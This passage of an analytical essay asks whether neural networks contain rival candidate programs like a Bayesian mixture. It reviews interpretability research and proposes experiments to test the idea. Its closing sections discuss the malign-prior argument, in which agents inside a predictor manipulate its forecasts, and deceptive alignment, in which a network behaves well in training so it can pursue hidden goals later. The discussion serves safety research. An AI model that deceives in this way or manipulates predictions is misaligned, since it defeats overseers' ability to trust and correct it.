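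Learning speed matters as well. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long small transformers took to memorize random labels and how long they took to generalize on modular division. Memorizing took about

12 × e^(11.1f)

passes through the data, where f is the share of the model's estimated storage capacity that the labels fill. At f = 0.5 this is about 3,100 passes, and at f = 0.1 about 37. The same dataset fills a smaller share of a larger model, so larger models memorize faster.

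Some smaller models had enough capacity to memorize the division problems but generalized immediately, because generalizing was faster. Grokking began at roughly the model size where memorizing became faster, though with a consistent offset. Song and Ye also predicted from their formulas that no model size would grok consistently once the modulus exceeded about 168. With moduli of 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried grokked in all ten runs.

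A fully Bayesian account of grokking also has to account for the speed of learning. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, calculate local learning coefficients for memorizing and generalizing solutions of small networks. When both solutions fit the data, the one with the lower coefficient has more posterior probability. But the dataset stays the same during grokking, so this preference doesn't change as training continues. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the theory to rank the solutions and the optimizer to explain the timing. Each solution is also a setting of the whole network, so a network that has reached one does not contain the other.

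### When the winners are only parts

The generalizing circuit for modular addition is a sum of smaller pieces. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with 512 hidden neurons that adds numbers modulo 23. Each neuron's 23 input weights can be written as a constant plus waves at 11 frequencies. After training, each neuron had essentially one frequency left.

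He and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequencies within a neuron grow at different rates. The frequency that comes to dominate starts out large and has the best-aligned input and output waves. Its lead grows exponentially, much as in the race between neurons. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, and the random start does help determine which frequency each neuron learns.

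But all 11 frequencies are present at the start only because any list of 23 numbers can be decomposed this way. The winning frequencies aren't complete programs either, since a single neuron gives a noisy answer. The network gets the sum right because neurons of the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so most of their errors cancel. This is close to Kaarel's picture of many weak circuits whose outputs add up to a good answer.

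### Behavior that fits a weighted average

The closest match to Bayesian updating comes from experiments on in-context learning, where a trained network adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights. For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of task. In the simplest, each sequence lists balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network predicts the next ball.

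A memorizing strategy, M, computes how likely it is that the balls came from each training urn. A generalizing strategy, G, estimates the mix of colors from the balls themselves. Suppose there are two training urns, with 80% and 30% red balls, and a sequence contains one red ball and nine blue ones. M assigns almost all the probability to the second urn, so it predicts a 30% chance that the next ball is red. G, which starts with all mixes equally likely, predicts a chance of 2/12, or about 17%. M predicts better than G on the training urns, but G predicts better on a new urn with 10% red balls.

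Wurgaft and colleagues modeled the network's forecast as

σ(η) × M + (1 − σ(η)) × G,

where σ converts the log odds η into a probability. They set the log odds to

η = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK.

N is the amount of training, ΔL is M's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and ΔK is a penalty for M's greater complexity. The team estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data and raising the compressed size to a power β. They fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' outputs.

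Early in training, the complexity penalty favors G. As training continues, M's lower loss counts for more and can eventually outweigh the penalty. With more urns, M has more to store, so the shift from G to M comes later. The formula predicted the networks' forecasts very well across many conditions, including some not used to fit it. For urns, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual forecasts was 0.97.

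Unlike in grokking experiments, evidence accumulated during training because the networks kept receiving new sequences. But the formula weights that evidence differently from Bayes' rule. In a Bayesian mixture, the log odds would grow in proportion to N. Here, if α were 0.5, a hundred times as much training would provide only ten times as much evidence. The complexity penalty also weakened as the networks got wider, whereas Solomonoff's prior depends only on the program.

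Wurgaft and colleagues chose the two strategies in advance, and their formula doesn't cover the earliest part of training, when neither strategy describes the network well. They also fitted the formula to the network's outputs without examining its weights, and a network can produce a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions without computing each prediction separately.

### The circuits behind the strategies

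In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the components. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K random processes with ten states, where the next state depends only on the current one. To see which connections between parts of the network affected the output, they replaced the signal through each connection with its average, one connection at a time.

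This revealed four circuits. Two generalize by estimating the next state from the sequence itself, one using the frequencies of single states and the other the frequencies of pairs. The better of these two is an induction circuit that averages over all earlier occurrences of the current state. The other two circuits identify which of the K training processes produced the sequence and retrieve stored information about that process.

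Gibson and colleagues explain the competition with a simple equation. If circuits a and b give the right next state probabilities p_a and p_b, the network's probability is

p = ϑp_a + (1 − ϑ)p_b,

where ϑ is a's share. Gradient descent on −log p pushes ϑ in proportion to (p_a − p_b)/p, so the circuit that currently predicts better gains influence. This is the part that resembles Bayes' rule.

The same share scales how fast each circuit learns. At ϑ = 0.9, it multiplies the learning signal for a by 0.9 and the signal for b by 0.1. Because the losing circuit learns more slowly, an early leader can win even if the other would eventually have predicted better. This differs from a Bayesian mixture, where losing weight doesn't change the program itself.

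Networks trained on fewer than about 94 processes memorized them without first forming the induction circuit, while networks trained on more formed the circuit. Two interventions that raised this threshold support the account. When the team slowed the learning of the induction circuit without changing the network's computation, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by giving the network a label for the process that had produced the sequence, it rose tenfold. How quickly each algorithm is learned therefore helps determine which one develops, although the equation is a simplified explanation and the team did not locate a single weight that acts as ϑ.

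With somewhat more than 94 processes, the induction circuit appeared first, but memorizing eventually replaced it because memorizing reached a lower loss. With more than about 7,000, the network probably couldn't store the processes well enough for memorizing to replace the induction circuit, however long training lasted.

Training built the induction circuit in response to the data, starting from attention that was spread almost evenly, and did not need a favorable initialization. In a simplified model, the team traced the circuit's growth to weak regularities in the data. For example, these processes are slightly more likely than chance to return to the state they were in two steps before, which leads the first layer to attend to the previous state. When the team removed that regularity, attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first.

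One of the memorizing circuits contains something like a Bayesian mixture. It averages information about pairs of states into a single internal signal, which seems to represent how probable each training process is, given the sequence so far. Copying the signal from one sequence into another made the network predict according to the first sequence's process. So a network can weigh many hypotheses by evidence within one run. But training had to build this mechanism, and all its hypotheses use the same decoder. The probabilities change as the network reads its input, while its weights stay fixed, so they don't describe how training chose among candidate programs.

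### Rivals that help each other form

One strategy can make a rival strategy easier to learn in a neural network, unlike in a Bayesian mixture. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on handwritten characters. Each input showed two labeled characters, then a third of the same class as one of them. The network had to label the third character.

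The network could copy the label of the matching character, which is in-context learning. Or it could use a hybrid strategy, memorizing the right label during training and using the input only to find that label among the two given. The team distinguished these strategies by swapping the labels. In-context learning dominated early, and the hybrid strategy later replaced it. Both were present to some degree between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

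The strategies shared the second layer, but in the first layer, attention moved during training from the previous item in the sequence to the current one. To confirm this, Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network. The swap hardly changed the behavior of versions saved after the initial phase of learning.

They then trained networks on data that only in-context learning could solve. Learning stalled for a long time, though one would expect the strategy to form more easily without a rival. In-context learning formed quickly when they supplied the second layer from a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. A second layer from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy also worked, but only if it was taken between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences into training.

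The order in which the strategies developed mattered, because once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, in-context learning no longer appeared, even on data that allowed both. Predictive success also mattered. When the matching character in the input was the same image as the one to be labeled, in-context learning became as useful as the hybrid strategy and persisted.

Starting weights may still affect which circuit a network ends up using. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies this in a three-layer transformer that can solve one task with any of three circuits, though each circuit has to form during training.

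### Subnetworks with a common core

The examples so far come from small networks that learned artificial tasks. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested whether BERT, an early language model, contains competing subnetworks after they fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence implies another. A network can often get this right by checking whether the sentences share words. That shortcut fails on harder tests. For example, "The doctor advised the president" doesn't imply "The president advised the doctor", though both sentences use the same words.

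The team pruned the same trained model 12 times, each time removing half of its attention heads and other large components. All the subnetworks came within 3 percentage points of the full model on ordinary examples, but they differed widely on the harder tests, with accuracy on one type ranging from 4.1% to 50.2%. The subnetworks look like rival programs that agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere.

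But nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including still smaller ones that failed almost completely on the harder tests. If pruning had chosen heads at random, those smaller subnetworks would have shared fewer than 0.0001 heads on average. Several of the nine detect words that appear in both sentences, so they seem to compute the shortcut. If so, removing them should improve the model on examples where the shortcut fails. The table shows how accuracy changed when Bhaskar and colleagues removed three of them from the full model.

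| Heads removed | Ordinary examples | Subject and object swapped | Misleading prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% |
| All three | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% |

The nine heads that support the shortcut are also essential to the generalizing solution. As the model learned to generalize, the smallest subnetwork that could match it on the harder tests grew, whereas in Merrill and colleagues' networks it shrank. The nine heads were in place before generalization began, and training apparently added others that use their outputs, so the generalizing solution extends the shortcut.

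The shortcut can work alone, at least roughly, since the small subnetworks still reached 74% to 76% on ordinary examples. It may come from pretraining rather than fine-tuning, because five of the nine heads also belong to the core of a model fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases. The team found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but cautions that much larger models might generalize differently.

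### How many programs could a network hold?

These networks contain at most a few distinct solutions, and storage limits make it unlikely that a larger network holds close to every possible program. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight. At that rate, a million weights could store 785 separate programs of 1,000 bits each, but there are 2^1,000, or about 10^301, bit strings of that length. Doubling the number of weights would make room for only 785 more programs, and the number of possible strings doubles with each bit added to their length.

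A network could hold more than 785 programs if they shared parts, such as the common decoder in Gibson and colleagues' memorizing circuit. But sharing makes them less independent. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, training the second layer for one strategy could first help the other and later make it impossible to learn. In BERT, deleting part of the shortcut destroyed the better solution.

A trained network could still hold a small mixture of algorithms. Two learned strategies can coexist for millions of training sequences, and influence can shift to the one that predicts better. Each strategy's share of influence also depends on weight norm, learning speed and the parts the two have in common, so the share doesn't reliably measure the evidence for that strategy. A solution that training never built has no influence, no matter how well it would have predicted.

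## Experiments that would separate the four readings

Wurgaft and colleagues predicted a network's forecasts by averaging two strategies, without looking at its weights. This doesn't show that the network contains two strategies, because many different sets of parts can produce the same forecasts.

Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. Someone picks one of them at random and keeps tossing it. A Bayesian mixture starts with half its weight on each coin, so it gives the first toss a 50% chance of heads. If that toss lands heads, A's weight rises to 80%, and the forecast chance of heads on the next toss becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

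We can add a third hypothesis, C, that one of the two coins was picked at random, and give A, B and C a third of the weight each at the start. After one head, A has 53% of the weight, B 13% and C 33%, and the forecast is again 68%. The two mixtures give the same forecasts after every possible sequence of tosses, but after one head A's weight is 80% in the first and 53% in the second. If C had all the weight from the start, its weight would stay at 100% while its forecasts kept improving.

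A single formula can make the same forecasts with no coins in it. If d is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, the chance of heads is

0.2 + 0.6 × 4^d / (1 + 4^d).

This gives 50% at d = 0 and 68% at d = 1. One can read the fraction as A's weight, but a network could compute the whole formula from a running count, without any part that computes the prediction for coin A alone.

The strategies in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula can be split up in the same way. The memorizing strategy is an average over the training urns, and the generalizing strategy is an average over all possible urns, so the formula could be rewritten as one average over urns, with no separate strategies. To find out what a network holds, experimenters have to define in advance what counts as a candidate and then examine or change the weights.

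### Planting two rival rules

The most direct test is to build a network known to contain two candidates and see what training does to them. A researcher would first train two small networks separately on lists of bits. Network A learns whether the first three bits contain an odd number of ones, and network B learns the same for the next three, so they disagree on half of all inputs. The researcher scales their outputs so that each gives its own answer a probability of 80%, then copies both into one wide network, where each supplies half its usual output and the other weights start small and random. The researcher also keeps frozen copies of A and B.

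Next, train the wide network on inputs where the rules disagree and B is right. At regular intervals, fit the network's score for an answer (its log odds) as

score = c_A × (frozen A's score) + c_B × (frozen B's score) + remainder.

The experiment tracks log(c_B / c_A). In a Bayesian mixture, each example multiplies the odds for B by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which adds 1.39 to the log odds. A learning rate could rescale that increment, so the experiment tests whether the log ratio rises linearly with the evidence.

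The next step is to repeat the experiment with a third subnetwork, C, that already assigns the right answer a probability of 99.9%. In a mixture, C would take weight from A and B, but the odds between A and B would change exactly as before. Gradient descent instead changes c_A and c_B in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the whole network assigns to the right answer. The scores of A and B cancel at first, so p is 0.5 without C and 0.999 with it. Both coefficients therefore initially change 500 times more slowly with C.

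Even without C, gradient descent could push c_A below zero, because the opposite of A's answer is right on all these examples. The log ratio would then be undefined. A Bayesian mixture never gives a program negative weight.

The separate-candidates reading predicts a straight line with or without C, and that A and B, run alone, still behave like their frozen copies. The kernel and landscape readings both predict that C stalls the change, but the insides of A and B should hardly change on the kernel reading, whereas they can take on new roles on the landscape reading. The redundancy reading predicts the least here, because the experimenter has put in two different functions. It most naturally predicts that A's weights end up idle or become further copies of B.

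The main confound is size, because a subnetwork with larger weights can gain or lose influence faster for reasons unrelated to evidence. Swapping which rule is right and averaging the results would mostly remove this effect. A straight line would show only that training *can* reweight finished candidates, since a randomly initialized network may not contain any. Martinelli and colleagues' test with a fifth neuron was a partial version of this experiment, because it planted one set of promising starting weights instead of two finished rules.

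### Changing the rule after training

A Bayesian mixture keeps its losing programs intact, so they can recover quickly when the data change. If a network also stores losing candidates in its low-weight connections, scrambling those connections should eliminate this quick recovery.

To test this, train a network on one rule and find the small weights it can lose without becoming less accurate. Make three copies of the network. Leave one untouched, shuffle the small weights within each layer of the second, and delete them from the third. Shuffling preserves the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. After checking that all three copies still follow the old rule, train them on a new one and count the steps each needs to reach, say, 95% accuracy.

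On the separate-candidates reading, the untouched copy should relearn fastest. On the other three, the untouched and shuffled copies should relearn equally fast. If the small weights are only repetition, even deleting them should barely slow relearning. If they supply random features (the kernel reading) or ways out of places where training gets stuck (the landscape reading), a new random arrangement should work as well as the old one, but deletion should slow relearning. This experiment therefore can't distinguish the kernel and landscape readings.

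The biggest confound is that the small weights may hold useful traces of training that fall far short of a complete rule. An untouched copy could relearn faster because it still has a few good features. It would help to run the test both with rules that fitted the early training data until later data ruled them out and with entirely new rules. If the untouched copy is faster only on the rules that once fitted its data, the traces probably came from training, not the random start. A candidate that was there from the start should also help with some entirely new rules, but the experimenter can't know in advance which ones, so the test needs many of them.

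### Comparing a network with its linear approximation

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a network trains like its linear approximation, since two models can be equally accurate for different reasons. Modular addition allows a closer comparison because researchers know what the finished circuit computes. As *Grokking Can Be Steered* sets out, the score for each possible answer c to a + b is a sum of waves,

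cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

over a few frequencies k, where p is now the modulus. Every wave peaks at the right answer.

Researchers could train a full network and its linear approximation on the same sums, starting from the same random weights, and then fit waves of different frequencies to each model's scores. To find out which frequencies a model depends on, they could remove the strongest ones and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random frequencies. They would remove frequencies from the first-layer weights in the full network, and from the learned changes to those weights in the linear model.

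The kernel reading predicts the same waves in both models. So does the separate-candidates reading, because a circuit that is complete at the start needs only more influence, which a linear model can give it by raising its output weights. The landscape reading predicts that the full network will build a circuit that the linear model lacks. The redundancy reading makes no prediction, because it concerns how many ways a function can be written, not how training finds one.

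The comparison needs a baseline, because two ordinary networks trained on the same sums differ a lot. In "Grokking Can Be Steered", the scores of networks that differed only in their random start had a correlation of 0.446. Networks trained with different learning rules had correlations of 0.427 to 0.467, so changing the rule made no more difference than changing the start. A correlation of 0.45 between a full network and its linear approximation would therefore not be evidence that they use different circuits.

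Slow training is the main confound. Linearized image networks failed to fit even the training data, and a missing circuit could mean only that gradient descent had not finished. With a modulus of 31 there are only 961 sums, so one can solve the linear model's equations directly, without gradient descent.

The result may also depend on when the approximation starts. If grokking is a move from kernel-like training to feature learning, the features improve during training. A 2025 framework cited by He and colleagues splits feature learning into two stages, in which neurons first learn features independently and then interact. Taking the linear approximation at several points in training would show when the features became good enough for a linear model to learn the rest of the task.

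### Taking the weights apart

The remaining approach is to divide a trained network's weights into parts and test whether any part, or group of parts, is a complete rule. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a way to find the parts called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It writes the full list of weights as a sum,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

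where each part P is a list as long as θ. Unlike a mask, which keeps or deletes each weight, this can divide one weight among several parts. The method looks for parts that add up to the original weights, that are each simple, and of which the network needs as few as possible on any one input. To judge which parts an input needs, it uses gradients to estimate their effects, keeps the few with the largest, and trains those to reproduce the network's output.

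Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew or believed they knew. One network had 50 hidden neurons but had learned 100 small functions, one for each input, so each neuron had to contribute to several. The method recovered a part for each function. Removing half the parts barely changed the output for a given input if the part for that input's function remained. However, some parts also contained a bit of a second function, and in another toy network the recovered weights were about 10% too small.

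Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradient estimates with random removals. Their method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that each respond to one input direction and produce one output direction. A small helper network predicts how much each piece matters for a given input. The method then shrinks each piece by a random amount, which can be larger for pieces that seem to matter less, and checks that the output stays the same. This recovered the known mechanisms in the toy networks at almost exactly their correct size.

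The two methods disagreed about the network with 100 functions. Both found 100 parts in its first matrix. In the second, the older method found about 100 parts, while the newer one found 50 pieces that always work together and so count as one part. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute this to a poor setting in the older method, which is plausible. But this is also an example of the two-coin problem in the weights. A matrix that passes two signals through unchanged can be split equally well into one piece for each signal, or into one piece for their average and one for their difference.

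*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million weights. The new version also uses an adversary, which searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage. The method found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needed about 205 at each position in a text.

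The model uses the other 98% of the pieces on other text, so they have different jobs and are not losing candidates, and their inactivity doesn't show how well they predict. The pieces that the team traced in detail, which did things like help close brackets or choose between "his" and "her", look like parts of one large rule.

Bushnaq and colleagues also explain how a decomposition could produce complete programs that aren't in the network. It could have one made-up part for each training example, which gives the network's answer on that example alone, plus a leftover part that makes the sum equal the original weights. This decomposition is only a lookup table and reveals nothing about the network, but it perfectly passes a test that removes all the unneeded parts together. Requiring the output to stay the same whichever combination of unneeded parts is removed rules it out.

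Their decomposition meets this requirement only partly. After 20 search steps, the adversary could change the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, and after 320 steps by 40.2, enough to wreck them. Keeping only the pieces that seemed to matter also raised the model's loss from 2.71 to around 2.95, which the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training.

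Larger models are harder still. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone don't determine the right decomposition, and they tie each piece to a feature in the model's internal signals. They tested whether a language model could pick out which of five text examples didn't belong with a given piece. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it was right 62% of the time with their method and 20% with the adversarial one, the same as guessing. They also decomposed a matrix from Qwen-3-8B. But they dropped the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights, and a single matrix can't contain a complete program from input to output.

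One could separate the four readings by grouping the pieces, running each group alone on the whole task, and comparing the groups on unfamiliar inputs. If the network holds separate candidates, there should be groups that each do the whole task but disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The redundancy reading predicts groups that agree everywhere, along with weights that no input needs. On the kernel reading, the trained network should be the starting network plus a small change spread over many of its initial features. The landscape reading predicts pieces of one rule that were not there at the start. In modular addition, He and colleagues' network fits the landscape reading best, although its random start influences which frequency each neuron learns.

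The main confound is that these methods favor small pieces and need a further step to group them, with an adjustable trade-off between a few large groups and many small ones. A method could easily split a complete rule into fragments and never regroup them. The wide network with two planted rules would be a good check, because if a method can't find competing rules there, its failure to find them in other networks is only weak evidence that they are absent.

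Bushnaq and colleagues suggest extending their decomposition to split each training step, which is a small change to the weights, into a part that strengthens or weakens existing pieces and a part that creates something new. This would help show whether training selects or constructs. The matrices they decomposed have about 28 million weights, and 10,000 pieces can account for at most 10,000 independent directions among them. If a step pointed in a random direction, about 0.04% of its squared length would come from rescaling existing pieces. A much larger share early in training, measured with pieces found in the random starting network, would be good evidence for selection.

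### The predictions side by side

| Experiment | Separate candidates | Redundancy | Kernel | Landscape | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant two rival rules, with and without a third part that fits | Log ratio follows the evidence in both cases | Loser goes idle or copies the winner | Third part stalls the change; features stay fixed | Third part stalls the change; features are rebuilt | Proposal; related tests exist |
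| Shuffle or delete small weights, then change the rule | Shuffling slows relearning | Neither matters much | Only deletion slows relearning | Only deletion slows relearning | Proposal |
| Train the network and its linear approximation | Same circuit | No prediction | Same circuit | Only the full network builds the circuit | Proposal |
| Decompose the weights | Groups that each do the whole task and disagree on new inputs | Groups that agree everywhere, plus idle weights | Starting network plus a small, diffuse change | Pieces of one rule, absent at the start | Run in part |

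No single row separates all four readings cleanly. The third subnetwork in the planting experiment is probably the most informative addition, because the Bayesian rule and gradient descent lead to such different results there. Decomposition methods exist and work on toy networks, but testing whether groups of pieces are rivals, the step that matters most here, has only been proposed.

### What current tools can show

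Interpretability research on large models has been moving away from complete decomposition. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components, but now puts more effort into work that could help with safety within about 18 months. This work includes investigating why a model misbehaved and monitoring its internal signals for reasoning it doesn't write down. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

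The newer tools are good at showing what a model is representing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers, including intermediate steps in its reasoning. The lens could show that a model is representing two possible answers, but not whether two programs produced them or one program computed both, just as we couldn't tell from the forecast of 68% how many coins were involved.

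Some researchers are more optimistic about finding the parts themselves. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B in which Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. Other interpretability researchers were less impressed. Even if the estimate is right, a neuron with one clear job is only a component, while the separate-candidates reading requires complete programs. The planting and relearning experiments don't depend on any of these tools, only on networks small enough to train many times.

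## What each reading implies for malign hypotheses

Whether a network holds complete rival programs matters most if one of them could be an agent. This worry came from work on Solomonoff induction, not neural networks. In a 2016 blog post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's mixture contains programs that simulate whole worlds, and that agents in those worlds could take control of its forecasts. Xu (2020) developed the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

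### How a short program can contain an agent

The argument has five steps:

1. Solomonoff's prior penalizes a program for its length but not for its running time. A program that runs an entire universe from simple laws can therefore be shorter than one that describes a single planet.
2. Some simple universes probably produce life and eventually agents that make plans. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule.
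3. To make forecasts, the program also needs a rule for reading symbols out of its universe, such as "report this cell at regular intervals".
4. Agents who discover the laws of their universe could work out that someone elsewhere may be using it to make predictions, and which cells that person is probably reading.
5. They could then control those cells, predict accurately until their program has gained weight, and mispredict when a false forecast would lead to a decision they want.

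Xu guesses that it would take about 16 bytes to specify the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading out a cell, with 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. By the time anyone uses the mixture for an important decision, it will have processed perhaps a million bytes of data, so any program still in contention has to be about that long. The agents' universe takes up at most a thousandth of that length.

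The agents can also concentrate on the cases they care about. The prior depends on the programming language used to measure length, and Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a language that favors a given group of agents. If one decision in a thousand is important, agents who ignore the rest can give the important cases a billion to a trillion times as much probability, which is equivalent to shortening the program by 30 to 40 bits. Xu acknowledges that these numbers are rough, but the argument only needs one such universe to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well.

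### Objections and replies

A program that predicts accurately and then switches to false predictions seems longer than one that stays accurate, so the accurate one should get more weight. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws of a universe. Agents who evolve there plan the switch themselves, so it doesn't have to be written into the program.

Agents from different universes might also want different things, so their influence could cancel out. Xu thinks one simple universe could dominate, because each additional bit of length halves a program's weight. Even if a hundred universes had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1% and take all the gains when it acted.

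It's less clear that the agents could control the right cells. A simple readout rule would probably start at the beginning of their universe, long before they existed. They also can't observe the rule from the inside, so they might never learn whether their efforts had any effect. Christiano answers that honest programs need complicated rules too, such as "start reading from this person's keyboard in this year", and the agents only have to do better than programs that predict equally well. This addresses the complexity of the readout rule, but a civilization would still have to put resources into a project that never gives it any feedback.

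The guarantee limits the mixture's total loss but not when the errors occur, so it doesn't rule out such an attack. Suppose a disaster is coming. An honest program of 1,000 bits assigns it a probability of 90%, but malign programs bring the mixture's probability down to 0.1%. When the disaster happens, the mixture's loss exceeds the honest program's by log₂(0.9/0.001) ≈ 10 bits, about 1% of the 1,000 bits that the guarantee allows.

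Matolcsi (2024) drops most of this machinery in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. The argument involves a superintelligent predictor that honestly forecasts what people will observe after a decision, such as whether to fight a neighboring alien civilization or give in to its demands. The predictor might reason that simulations of such moments take few resources to run, so it's probably in one. If the simulators are likely to prefer the aliens, they would probably make giving in look successful. The predictor then forecasts that giving in will go well, and real people who rely on the forecast give in.

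Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is to ask for probabilities when the stakes differ. Suppose there are a million simulated predictors for every real one, but a real predictor's decision affects a billion times as many resources as a simulated one's. A predictor is then far more likely to be in a simulation, yet the real case matters 1,000 times as much in expectation. A forecast that ignores the stakes is therefore open to manipulation even if it is honest. Matolcsi adds that the problem probably doesn't matter in practice, at least for some time, because there are more ordinary reasons why such predictors are hard to build and dangerous to use.

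*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) partly revises Wyeth's earlier view that the mixture would be right to take simulators seriously if they were really that likely, so there was no attack to worry about. Wyeth changed position because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that the predictor is inside the world it predicts. Without that assumption, the predictor's data could come from the middle of a star, so it is a surprising coincidence that they come from a decision-maker's camera. Simulators who copy only decision-makers would explain the coincidence. We shouldn't need that explanation, because we already know that anything making predictions about our world is part of it.

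Running more simulations helps the simulators less than one might expect, because specifying one of a trillion copies takes about 40 bits, so each copy gets about a trillionth of the weight that a single one would. Their world also has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and contain agents who care about other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them. The hypothesis loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. If important moments are those with short descriptions, they become rarer over time, since fewer than 1,024 moments can have descriptions shorter than ten bits. Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument, but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

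### What changes when computation is limited

Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, thinks this is a serious problem for the agents' plan. The agents are part of a computable program, so they can't simulate someone who uses the mixture. They could simulate someone using a practical substitute, but that substitute would have to favor fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe is extremely slow. The plan works only if the agents can understand a predictor well enough to steer it without being able to run it.

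One commenter replied that such gaps are common. For example, an expert on a government panel can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and can exploit this without simulating the government. A predictor leaves room for a cleverer program inside it unless it uses its computing power perfectly, and real predictors don't. The reply is persuasive about inefficient predictors in general, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the story about evolved civilizations, which depends on programs having unlimited running time.

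A prior can penalize running time directly. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a measure derived from the fastest way to compute the data. Such a "speed prior" makes simulated universes much less likely. But as Xu recounts, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that a fast program can run a search that may find a slower, malign program.

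A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggested averaging only over programs below a fixed length and running time, which preserves the guarantee about total error. The reply was that simulating our universe would take far too long, so the cutoff would also exclude the true explanation of the data. The best remaining program might be an efficient predictor with its own goals, which could choose when to make its errors and still satisfy the guarantee.

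Xu's agents exploit the choice of programming language, and more data may not remove the effect of that choice on a predictor that someone could build. The usual reassurance is that different versions of Solomonoff's prior converge as data accumulate, but Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations to them don't always converge.

An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each output. If each layer advanced the Game of Life by one tick, a network with 100 layers could simulate only 100 ticks, far too few for life to evolve. The network can therefore contain an agent only if its weights describe one more or less directly. Describing an agent takes many more bits than describing the laws of a simple universe, so the objection that malign programs are more complex regains much of its force. A language model that writes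 out its reasoning can take many more steps, but still not nearly enough to evolve a civilization.

A network could still reason *about* simulators without simulating them, as Matolcsi's predictor does. In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the danger requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning ability to work out what simulators might want. Kosoy thinks this could apply to neural networks. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano also considers the prior implicit in fitting a neural network "wrong" and a safety problem. These arguments are about a network that already reasons very well, so they don't imply that its random starting weights contain an agent.

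### Deceptive alignment

A separate worry is that a trained network could have hidden aims of its own. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) defines deceptive alignment as a network performing well in training *because* it is trying to look aligned, so that it can pursue something else later. Hubinger borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to please the child, and some want the company for their own purposes. Deceptive alignment corresponds to hiring the third kind of candidate.

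In Christiano's argument, the agents live in a simulated world inside one program of a mixture, and they try to influence whoever uses the forecasts. A deceptively aligned network is itself the agent and isn't simulating anyone. Besides having a hidden goal, the network has to understand that it is in training, and its goal has to extend beyond the current training step, or it would gain nothing by cooperating now.

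Malign hypotheses in a mixture and deceptive networks both behave well as long as good behavior is useful to them, so neither a mixture's accurate forecasts nor a network's training score is enough to rule them out. The two worries are most alike under the separate-candidates reading, where a deceptive network is one more candidate that might be present from the start.

### Deceptive tickets

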